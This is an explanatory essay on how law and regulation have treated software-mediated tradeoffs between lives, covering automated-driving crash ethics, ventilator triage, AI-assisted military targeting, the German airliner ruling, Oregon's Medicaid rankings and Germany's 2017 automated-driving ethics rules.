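# How regulators have treated algorithmic life-and-death tradeoffs in vehicles, triage and weapons

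## What it means to trade one life against another

An algorithmic life-and-death tradeoff arises when software helps lower one person's chance of dying in a way that raises someone else's. Regulators have faced such tradeoffs in automated driving, triage (the rationing of treatment when a hospital cannot treat everyone) and weapons. They have usually responded with prohibitions, though they have prohibited quite different things.

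### A car, a ventilator and a strike

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) opens with a self-driving car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. The car cannot brake in time, so it can either stay on course and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. Goodall presents the case mainly to criticize it, arguing that real crashes offer more than two options and that nobody knows the outcomes in advance.

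Actual incidents are messier and mostly less lethal. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) describes a Waymo robotaxi that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver inside needed 175 days off work. US workplace-safety data that the news site TechCrunch obtained list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and its competitor Zoox in 2024 and 2025. The count is a poor guide to the injury rate because, as *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) notes, the companies were also driving many more test miles. Hurting an adult's back to spare a child is a tradeoff, even though most people would approve of it. The people in the car also bear the risk from false alarms. Zoox drivers described hard braking when the system wrongly detected something on the road.

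In the hospital case, an intensive care unit is full when a 35-year-old man arrives who will die without a ventilator. The only way to give him one is to disconnect an 83-year-old man who also needs it. Ritov and Garcia (2022), in *Ventilator allocations*, gave this choice to people playing hospital administrators. In the plain version, a slight majority, 55.6%, would disconnect the older man.

In the third case, suppose that military planners want to destroy a weapons store beside an apartment block and expect the blast to kill some of the residents. Software already plays a large part in choosing targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyzes satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify potential targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. One strike in that war hit a school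 in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. A strike on a school may result from a mistake about what the building is, in which case nobody weighed civilian lives against a military advantage. Planners make that tradeoff when they know that civilians are there and attack anyway. The law of war permits this within the limits of proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

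### Explicit and implicit tradeoffs

A tradeoff is explicit when someone has stated a rule, weight or score that determines whose life or safety gives way to whose. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and the software must decide whether a better view from the left lane is worth the danger of moving there. The software multiplies the magnitude assigned to each bad event by the event's probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, colliding with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, and losing the camera's current view 10. Hitting a pedestrian has a probability of 0.001%, so it adds a penalty of 1. Colliding with an oncoming vehicle is ten times as likely and adds 2. Anyone who reads these magnitudes can see that hitting one pedestrian counts as much as five collisions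 with oncoming vehicles, and can object to that weighting. Goodall cautions that the numbers are only examples and that no car may ever have used them.

An implicit tradeoff is a ranking of lives that no one wrote down but that can be inferred from a system's behaviour. Goodall finds one in another patent, which describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The software moves the car away from the truck and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Goodall expects that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, though none of those drivers agreed to this shift in risk.

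Software that leaves out risk still, in effect, ranks some people's safety above others'. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared three planners, programs that choose a car's path, across 2,000 simulated scenarios. One minimized the risk to the car, one aimed to distribute risk fairly among road users, and the third, a standard planner, did not consider risk. The researchers could still measure how much risk the standard planner's choices posed to the car, to other road users, and to vulnerable ones such as cyclists.

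Simple arithmetic turns behaviour of this sort into a number. Take risk in Goodall's sense, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and let one unit be a one-in-a-million chance of death. Suppose a car accepts 3 extra units of risk to a cyclist in order to remove 2 units from its passenger. Then:

implied exchange rate = risk added to the cyclist ÷ risk removed from the passenger = 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

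A car that weighs the two people's risks consistently would add 3 units to the cyclist's risk to take 2 units off the passenger's only if it counted each unit of the passenger's risk at least 1.5 times as much as a unit of the cyclist's. Over a million such manoeuvres, this choice would on average kill three cyclists and save two passengers.

One observed choice sets only a minimum for the car's exchange rate. If the same car declines to add 4 units of risk to the cyclist for the same 2-unit gain, its rate lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2. Further observations narrow the range. The rate might come from a comfort setting, a rule about lane markings or the software's training data, so it describes what the car does without showing that anyone intended it. It might also change from one road to the next, in which case the car has several exchange rates rather than one consistent policy.

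### Statistical and identified lives

The cyclist and the passenger in that calculation are statistical lives, people whom the engineers know only as a probability of death across a group. The child at the tunnel is an identified life, a particular person in danger now. The difference depends partly on timing. Engineers may write the software years before the crash, as Goodall observes, and at that point the child is still a statistical life.

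Governments routinely put a price on statistical lives. The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is what a group of people would together pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. Officials use it to judge whether a safety improvement is worth its cost. It does not give anyone the right to kill a person by paying that amount, and most people would not consult it before rescuing trapped miners, as Goodall says of an earlier, lower figure. He suggests that the value of a life in a car's calculations should rise steeply as death becomes more certain.

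A regulator that uses a single value of a statistical life (VSL) gives every life the same weight. In 2024, the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that instead valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and returned to one value for all ages, citing legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

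Health services more often count years than lives. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines the length of life that a treatment adds with its effect on the quality of that life. A year in full health counts as 1, so ten years at half quality come to 5 QALYs. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which medicines are worth buying, now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. For ultra-rare diseases the threshold can rise to between £100,000 and £300,000, so the health service may pay several times as much for the same gain in health. The method can also disadvantage disabled patients, because if a year with an impairment scores below 1, extending a disabled person's life by a year yields fewer QALYs than doing the same for someone in full health.

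Whether ordinary people treat the two sorts of life differently is less settled than textbooks suggest. When Ritov and Garcia gave their two ventilator patients names, the share of participants willing to disconnect the older man fell from 55.6% to 42.6%. Pooling three studies with 1,074 participants, they estimated that names reduced this share by about 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 18). In one of the studies, some participants considered a hypothetical future case, roughly as an official drafting a triage plan would. Their average willingness to disconnect was 4.24 on a 7-point scale, almost the same as for unnamed patients in the present (4.28) and higher than for named ones (3.74).

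Whether the older patient was already on the ventilator seems to have mattered more than the names. With no names in the story, the preference for the younger man averaged 5.39 when both patients arrived together and 4.35 when the older one was already on the ventilator. This comparison is rough because the two groups answered differently worded questions, but the gap is about twice the one that names produced.

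The related claim that people give more to identified victims has done poorly in replications. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known donation experiment with 2,003 participants and found no support for the claim. FORRT's entry for *Sympathy and callousness*, in a register of replication attempts, records a failure to replicate a second such experiment. These results do not refute Ritov and Garcia, because giving money is different from switching off a ventilator, but they are a reason to be cautious about an 11-point effect among paid online participants. The distinction between a person in danger now and a probability of harm does not depend on the psychology, since a law can treat the two differently however donors behave.

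### Why people resist the comparison

There is better evidence that people dislike seeing a life openly compared with money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a taboo tradeoff as one between a sacred value, such as a life, and a secular one, such as money. A tragic tradeoff is one between two sacred values. They gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the tragic versions, Robert has one liver for two dying boys. In the taboo versions, he can spend $1 million on a transplant to save five-year-old Johnny or spend it on equipment and salaries. The versions also differed in what Robert chose and whether he chose quickly or after long thought.

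Readers rated their outrage at Robert's decision on a 7-point scale. Outrage was 5.71 when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. It was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, so considering the price raised outrage by about two points even though he did what readers wanted. But when Robert had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, readers were angrier at a quick decision (4.37) than at a slow one (3.18).

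So people resist pricing a life more than choosing between lives, though not everyone does. In an earlier experiment with student political activists, libertarians were scarcely annoyed by the sale of votes or organs, but there were only 12 of them. The resistance also depends on wording. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

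None of these experiments involved software, but they suggest that carmakers have an uncomfortable incentive to hide how their vehicles trade one life against another. A carmaker that publishes its weights reveals that it has considered the tradeoff, which it could avoid revealing by leaving the same weights implicit in how its vehicles position themselves in a lane. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a community that declares a value infinite is expressing a preference, and that its actual choices may contradict the declaration.

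### Four kinds of prohibition

A regulator can forbid counting lives against each other, known as offsetting (in German, Aufrechnung). Such a rule would stop a programmer from instructing a car to swerve into one pedestrian to spare five. It is much harder to apply to where a car drives within its lane, because over millions of miles any distribution of risk sacrifices some statistical lives and saves others.

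A prohibition on personal features bars software from using characteristics such as age, sex, disability or physical condition as inputs. Goodall shows its appeal with the case of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Software that maximizes safety will always steer into the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, which puts the more careful rider at a disadvantage. Goodall concludes that perhaps a car should not use some information at all, or that maximizing safety is too simple a goal. Rule 9 of Germany's 2017 ethical rules for automated driving combines this prohibition with the one on offsetting.

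In medicine the line is harder to draw, because a prognosis is a fact about someone's body. The SOFA score, used in many triage plans, openly ranks patients by physical condition, measuring organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24. Removing a feature from an algorithm also doesn't remove the influence of other features correlated with it. Goodall imagines a car that keeps a longer distance behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash. It could end up hitting small, cheap cars more often, and therefore people on low incomes, even though the software has no information about anyone's income.

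Other prohibitions concern who decides, and may require a human rather than the machine to make the final choice. Such a rule changes who applies the ranking of lives but leaves the ranking itself intact. Its effect depends largely on how the human decides, since a person approving a list of targets compiled by software may exercise real judgment or simply sign it.

The broadest prohibition covers a whole class of system, regardless of the weights it contains. The usual example is a ban on autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Under such a ban, regulators don't have to inspect any weights, and the debate is instead about how to define the class and which existing weapons already fall within it.

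### When a prohibition has held up

A prohibition of any of these kinds has held up if it passes four tests:

- In force: no legislature, court or agency has repealed, annulled or withdrawn it.
- Binding: someone can enforce it against those who build or use the system. A recommendation or an ethics code fails here, however widely people cite it.
- Tested: it has survived a real challenge, such as a lawsuit, an epidemic or a war. A rule that no one has yet had a reason to break has not passed.
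- Effective: systems behave differently because of it.

The first two tests can be settled by little more than reading the law. Effectiveness is the hardest to establish, partly because it requires comparing the system with what designers would have built anyway. A maker can also delete a forbidden weight from the code while the car still accepts 3 units of added risk to a cyclist for every 2 it removes from a passenger. Detecting this means measuring how the system behaves, which few prohibitions require anyone to do.

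## Three legal rules on weighing lives, 1977 to 2010

Regulators writing rules for software drew on three older, conflicting bodies of law. German constitutional law forbids the state to sacrifice innocent people to save others. American disability law lets officials rank medical treatments and fund only those above a cutoff, but restricts the criteria they may use to rank them. The law of war requires commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military gain.

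### The hijacked airliner

Germany's parliament passed the Aviation Security Act with two events in mind. The first was the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was in January 2003, when an armed man took a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands.

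Section 14(3) of the Act, in force from January 2005, allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft. They first had to observe it, warn it and try to reroute it, then try lesser measures such as warning shots. They could shoot it down only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The defence minister or the minister's deputy had to give the order.

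Six people who often flew challenged section 14(3) in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court thought it unreasonable to make them wait until they were on a hijacked plane before they could challenge it. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (case 1 BvR 357/05), the court declared the section void on two separate grounds.

One ground concerned the federal parliament's powers rather than the value of life. The German constitution, the Basic Law, leaves policing largely to the federal states. The armed forces may help the states in a disaster or grave accident, but the court held that they may not use military weapons to do so. The Act also let a single minister order a deployment across state borders, although the Basic Law requires the whole cabinet to decide. Because parliament had no power to pass section 14(3), the court struck down all of it, even as applied to a plane with nobody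 on board.

Lepsius (2006), in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, observes that the judges could have decided the case on the first ground alone, the missing power. Parliament could then have supplied that power by amending the constitution. But the Basic Law does not allow any amendment that affects human dignity, so the second ground, dignity, prevents a later parliament from bringing the provision back.

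The Basic Law protects both life and dignity, but it lets statutes limit only the protection of life. The court read the two guarantees together and reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens to them. If the state shoots them down to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means of rescue and so treats them as objects rather than as people with rights of their own. This reasoning does not depend on how many people are on the ground.

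The court rejected every reply from the Act's defenders. Some argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk of being shot down, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court answered that a life with minutes left has the same protection as any other, and that nobody could be sure the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had testified that interceptor crews learn little about what is happening inside a plane, even in ideal weather, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain a matter of speculation until the end. Lepsius thinks this evidence did much to persuade the judges. But they described the uncertainty as adding to the provision's existing faults, so better information would probably not have saved it.

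The hardest argument to answer was that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court held that the state has wide discretion in how it protects people but may use only constitutional means, which exclude killing innocent passengers. The duty not to kill therefore limits how the state may fulfil its duty to protect.

Many scholars thought this reasoning too hasty. The constitutional lawyer Josef Isensee argued that the ruling was a capitulation of human dignity, despite looking like a triumph, because the court considered only the dignity of the people in the plane and ignored that of the victims below. He thought it gave hostage-takers safe passage and let the state avoid responsibility. *Book Review Oliver Lepsius's Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*, a reply to Lepsius, adds that hijackers now have more reason to choose planes with innocent passengers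 on board. Clemens Binninger, a member of parliament from the governing coalition, said that the country might have to watch a plane fly into a building, according to the Humanistische Union's *Auf den Boden der Tatsachen zurückgeholt*.

Lepsius welcomed much of the judgment but warned that dignity is an all-or-nothing concept, which leaves parliament no room to regulate once a court invokes it. He was also astonished at how little the judges wrote about the duty to protect, since he could not imagine a better case for clarifying it. Their answer to Isensee was that hijackers would kill the people on the ground, whereas the state itself would kill the passengers. That answer will not satisfy anyone who cares mainly about how many people die.

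The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court found no breach of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers, because holding attackers responsible for what they have chosen to do respects them as people. In these cases the judges did weigh lives against each other, and they accepted that falling debris might kill someone. They said the armed forces should not shoot if deaths or injuries in a densely populated area were certain, but that otherwise the decision would depend on the individual case. The court was much more flexible about bystanders, who at that stage were statistical lives, than about the passengers.

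The judges also declined to decide whether someone who gave or carried out the order anyway would be guilty of a crime. They limited the ruling to deployments outside war, and left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice their lives to defend the state against an attack meant to destroy it.

*Defending the Indefensible* (2006), an essay on the blog Dorf on Law, treats the lack of a legal answer as a virtue. It argues that an official facing such a choice should consult her own conscience and face the consequences, because authorizing the act in advance would normalize something that should never be normal. This solution does not transfer well to software, because someone who programs a car to sacrifice one person for several others decides in advance, and no official consults her conscience when the crash happens. The court's judgment concerned what a legislature may authorize,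 so it did not settle what a private carmaker may program, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving later drew on it.

### Oregon's ranked list

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor Americans, to more people while paying for fewer treatments. A state commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, and Medicaid would stop paying for anything below a cutoff. The plan needed a federal waiver, and on 3 August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused to grant one until Oregon changed the list. The Americans with Disabilities Act, or ADA, had come into effect the month before.

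In the papers released with its refusal, the federal health department objected to the source of some of the numbers behind Oregon's ranked list of treatments (HHS, 1992). It had no objection in principle to ranking treatments or saving money. Oregon had surveyed residents by telephone about the quality of life in different states of health. People without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do, and Oregon's commission had noticed this pattern in its results. The department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less.

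Oregon argued that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking, but its own statistical analysis suggested otherwise. Replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places on the list, more than 50 services at least 50 places, and one service 161 places. One could test a modern algorithm the same way, by removing the suspect input and seeing how much the output changes.

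The commissioners had also adjusted the list by hand, partly for "quality of life" and "ability to function", and the department wanted these factors removed. It singled out liver transplants, which Oregon would not have covered for cirrhosis caused by alcohol (line 690) but would have covered for cirrhosis with other causes (line 366). The department could find no medical reason for the difference, such as a lower success rate, and it regarded alcoholism as a disability. It suggested that Oregon could instead follow Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, which covered patients with alcoholic cirrhosis if they had enough social support to help them through alcohol rehabilitation.

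HHS told Oregon that it could still consider many factors, including the cost of a procedure, as long as they were neutral as to disability. Its example of a lawful way to save money was a cut in covered hospital days from 20 to 14, which the Supreme Court had upheld.

NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier* reports that the Clinton administration approved a version of the plan in March 1993, though it still had concerns about the ADA and asked for further changes. The 1992 refusal has limited authority as a precedent because it was an agency's response to one application rather than a court ruling. It matters mainly as an early official statement that a ranking can discriminate through its weights.

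### The limits on QALYs

Congress put a similar idea into statute in 2010, when the Affordable Care Act added section 1182, *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, to the Social Security Act. The section restricts the use of QALYs as a cutoff for coverage.

Suppose a treatment costs $300,000 and adds ten years of life. For a patient in full health, this comes to 10 QALYs at $30,000 each. If officials score a year with a particular disability at 0.6, the same ten years come to 6 QALYs at $50,000 each for a patient with that disability. Under a threshold of $40,000 per QALY, officials would pay to treat the first patient but not the second, although both would gain ten years.

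Section 1182 bars the health secretary from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what Medicare covers. It also bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares treatments, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. England's NICE uses this kind of threshold.

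Another clause limits how the secretary may use research comparing treatments when making Medicare decisions. The secretary may not use the findings in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's. But the secretary may still compare how well alternative treatments extend life, even when the difference arises from a patient's age or disability. For example, the secretary may count a drug's poor results in frail patients against the drug.

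That distinction is less clear in practice, because the same illness can both shorten a patient's life and make it harder. The section also does not stop researchers elsewhere from calculating QALYs, and its limits on coverage apply to Medicare, not to Medicaid or a hospital's own triage plan. Writing about Oregon's Medicaid program in 2022, the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, still cited the 1992 refusal as a rejection of the QALY, but said it did not oppose cost-effectiveness analysis in general (NCD, 2022).

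### Proportionality in war

Article 51 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the military advantage. When an attack on a lawful target may also kill civilians nearby, Article 51(5)(b) applies a proportionality rule: the expected harm must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary law for the International Committee of the Red Cross, conclude that state practice has made this rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The rule therefore binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

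Article 57 sets out a procedure for applying the rule. Before striking the building beside the apartment block, planners must do everything feasible to verify that it really is a weapons store. They must then choose the means and methods that minimize civilian harm. If a daytime strike would probably kill 12 residents and a night strike 3, they must choose the night strike, provided it is feasible and works as well. If destroying a different store in open country would bring a similar advantage, they must attack that one instead. Otherwise, they must decide whether 3 deaths would be excessive. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive.

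The treaty gives no method for making that last comparison. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a meeting of about 20 experts in Quebec in June 2016. They divided the task into assigning values to civilian deaths and military advantage and then comparing them, which is difficult because the two have no common unit. The experts agreed that military advantage depends on context. Destroying the same tank may matter a great deal in one war and very little in another, so the number of civilian deaths the law permits for it also varies.

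The experts allowed much less variation on the civilian side. Several insisted that "a life is a life", whatever the person's age or political allegiance. One suggested giving extra weight to medical staff because they may save other civilians, but others were sceptical. The group generally rejected weighting lives by social role or moral considerations, partly because this could lead to counting some people, such as members of ethnic minorities, for less. So even the rule that requires weighing excludes most personal features of civilians. The experts accepted that in practice commanders are often more reluctant to endanger children.

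Reasonable commanders can still disagree. One expert described an attack that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and damage a school. The expert thought there was no clear answer to whether it would be lawful. Most of the group were content to leave commanders some discretion, though some regretted that states had published so little about what they consider excessive.

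Some armed forces use a matrix that rates a strike's military advantage and civilian harm as low, medium or high, and immediately rules out strikes with low advantage and high harm. Others assign numbers to both, and some require higher-level approval when expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. Many of the experts found such tools useful for supporting a commander's decision but not for replacing it. Automating the whole judgment would require a rule for how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and the treaty does not provide one.

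Uncertainty also plays a different part here than in the German case. The Federal Constitutional Court treated doubt about the hijackers' aims as a further reason not to shoot. Gisel records a suggestion that commanders should weigh each expected harm and benefit together with its likelihood, which would make doubt one more quantity in the calculation. The Red Cross's own commentary on the treaty is more cautious and says that civilians' interests should prevail when there is reason to hesitate.

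One of the Quebec experts pointed out that the problem of unlike units disappears when an attack is meant to stop the enemy from killing civilians, because the comparison is then between civilian lives and civilian lives. The choice over the hijacked airliner was similar. The German judges limited their ruling to deployments outside war, so a commander in wartime might have to make the same comparison that they forbade parliament to authorize in peacetime.

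## Germany's twenty rules for automated driving, 2014 to 2017

The trolley problem is a thought experiment about a runaway rail vehicle that will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill fewer. The German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a version in 1951 to ask whether the law should blame a railwayman for diverting the vehicle. The British philosopher Philippa Foot published another in 1967, in an article on abortion. By 2014, researchers such as Goodall were asking how software should choose between crashes, and in 2016 a carmaker and a German ministry had to deal with the question too.

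### A remark in Paris

At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. "Save the one in the car," he said, if that is the only death you can be sure of preventing. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, gives von Hugo's reasoning. Sacrificing the car could spare other people, but crashes are so chaotic that nobody knows what will happen to those people next. The car has more control over what happens to its occupants.

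The policy would also have suited customers. Earlier that year, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had reported in *Science* that people approved in principle of cars that save as many lives as possible, but most would not buy one that might endanger them to save others.

Daimler, the parent company, soon disowned the remark. In a statement reproduced in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company said the remark was a misquotation and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. It added that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. When Jalopnik asked *Car and Driver*, the magazine had not heard of any error. Even if Daimler kept its word and programmed no explicit tradeoffs, its cars' behaviour would still involve implicit ones.

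### The Moral Machine

Meanwhile, members of the public were answering the same question on the Moral Machine, a website researchers launched in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and asked which group that should be. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models.

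Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person and a cat. The site also varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car would have to swerve to spare them. This let the researchers estimate how much each of nine factors affected the answers, averaged over the others.

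The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how visitors from each had answered. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and especially strong in a Southern one, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence. Visitors from individualistic countries cared more about saving the greater number, and those from richer countries with stronger institutions were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally.

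Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the visitors were volunteers rather than a representative sample. The visitors also knew for certain who would live and who would die, which no real car could predict.

### The Commission

Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an Ethics Commission in July 2016, according to commission member Christoph Lütge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). It first met on 30 September, shortly before the interview caused trouble for Mercedes-Benz. Another member, Armin Grunwald, agreed in Science Media Center's *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016) that the Commission had to discuss extreme situations but warned that the public's interest in them could mislead.

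Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Its members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a Catholic bishop, a retired federal prosecutor, and the heads of the main automobile club and of the federation of consumer organizations. The two members from carmakers were Volkswagen's head of research and development and Renata Jungo Brüngger, the Daimler board member for integrity and legal affairs. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf chaired the working group on unavoidable harm.

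Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the Ethics Commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The report sets out twenty rules, then discusses the reasons for them and the points left open. It is mainly about cars that can drive without supervision in at least some conditions. The members admitted that no existing car had the information to predict the consequences of a crash reliably.

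### Avoiding the dilemma

Under Rule 2, officials may license automated cars only if the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The rule also gives the protection of individuals precedence over all other utilitarian considerations, but its licensing test compares total harm. If automated cars halved road deaths, some of the people they killed would probably have survived if humans had been driving. The commission's members accepted this, so they did not object to adding up risks across a population.

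Under Rule 5, designers must try to prevent dilemmas from arising. They can restrict where a car operates, improve its sensors and brakes, and program it to drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. This is probably the most useful rule for engineers, because it applies to all driving, not just rare crashes. It also favours cyclists and pedestrians, though the Ethics Commission did not say how much delay or danger a car's occupants should accept to protect them.

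Rule 7 requires a car in an unavoidable crash to accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. The members knew that this ranking could go wrong, since hitting a road tanker instead of a pedestrian might cause an oil spill, and other property damage might cut off a city's electricity. They adopted the rule anyway because it was technically feasible and would reduce harm in most cases.

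Under Rule 8, a choice between one human life and another cannot be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. The Ethics Commission gives the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk killing the children. If a programmer has already made the choice, the driver may die because of someone else's decision. The commission's members thought this would deprive people of their autonomy in matters of life and death, even if the programmer had chosen correctly.

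The report cites Patrick Lin's chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), which shows how arithmetic might settle a similar case without giving the driver a say. Suppose everyone in a collision has a one in three chance of dying. A crash with a school bus that involves 30 people would kill about 10, so the car should drive off the cliff and kill only its driver. A crash with another car carrying one person would involve two people and 0.67 expected deaths, so the car should stay on the road.

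Rule 8 also relies on the distinction in German criminal law between unlawful and blameworthy acts. A driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may later excuse the driver, depending on the circumstances and the pressure of the moment. A programmer writing a general rule months earlier is under no such pressure, so the Ethics Commission refused to turn the excuse into a rule for software.

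### Section 1.6

Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, and section 1.6 of the report tries to do so. It first says that lawmakers should observe the 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners, despite the controversy over it. It then argues that programming a car is different, because the programmer works with probabilities and does not know who the victims will be.

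The Ethics Commission says that software which minimizes the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The software would then have been in the interest of everyone beforehand, including the people it later kills. The members compare this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

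The argument is easier to check with an imaginary country where one million people mostly travel by car and another million mostly walk. A unit of risk is again a one-in-a-million chance of death, here on the road in a given year, so 40 units for each of a million people means 40 expected deaths.

| | Before | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each passenger | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Risk to each pedestrian | 20 | 10 | 25 |
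| Expected deaths per year | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Program A lowers everyone's risk by 10 units. About 40 people still die each year, but they all began the year safer than before, so none had a selfish reason to object to the program in advance. Program B also prevents 20 deaths, but it leaves the pedestrians worse off, so they did have a selfish reason to object. A regulator who only counted deaths would be indifferent between them, but the equal-risk argument supports A and rules out B.

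Even program A might fail a literal reading of "in equal measure". Ten units are a quarter of a passenger's risk but half of a pedestrian's, and the members did not specify whether they meant equal amounts or equal proportions. Hardly any real software would achieve either exactly. A weaker condition, that nobody's risk may rise, would still exclude program B and be much easier to apply.

In the next paragraph, the Ethics Commission says that nobody may infer from its argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It holds that killing or seriously injuring someone is wrong without exception, and that no one has a duty to die for others.

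But the equal-risk argument can justify this kind of sacrifice. Suppose six people are about to cross a road, five together and one alone, and chance decides who walks alone. A car with failed brakes will kill the five unless it swerves and kills the one. Before anyone knows who will be where, each person's chance of dying is 5 in 6 if the car stays on course and 1 in 6 if it swerves. Swerving therefore reduces everyone's risk equally, while sacrificing one person to save five.

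In real traffic, some people are usually more likely than others to be in the smaller group. A rule that steered cars towards smaller groups would endanger people who often walk or cycle alone and protect people who travel in full cars, so it might fail the equal-risk condition. But that would depend on the facts about traffic, whereas the ban on offsetting is supposed to be absolute.

The comparison with vaccination has a similar weakness. Nobody selects the few people whom a vaccine harms, but a car that swerves directs the danger at a particular person, even if the programmer never knew who it would be. The comparison works better for improvements such as stronger brakes, which might occasionally cause a death but do not direct the danger at anyone.

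The section adds an exception that the Ethics Commission's members could not agree on. If several people are already in immediate danger, it "would appear reasonable" to choose the course that kills the fewest people. If a skidding car must hit either three people on its left or one on its right, all four are already in danger, so the exception seems to apply. It is less clear whether the exception covers a person on the pavement whom the car could reach only by swerving. If anyone within the car's reach counts as already in danger, most of the ban no longer applies. The commission recommended further study.

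### Critics and replies

Critics call section 1.6 confused, and Rule 9 is easy to misread. Awad and colleagues wrote that Rule 9 leaves open whether cars may sacrifice the few to spare the many, although the rule expressly prohibits offsetting victims against one another.

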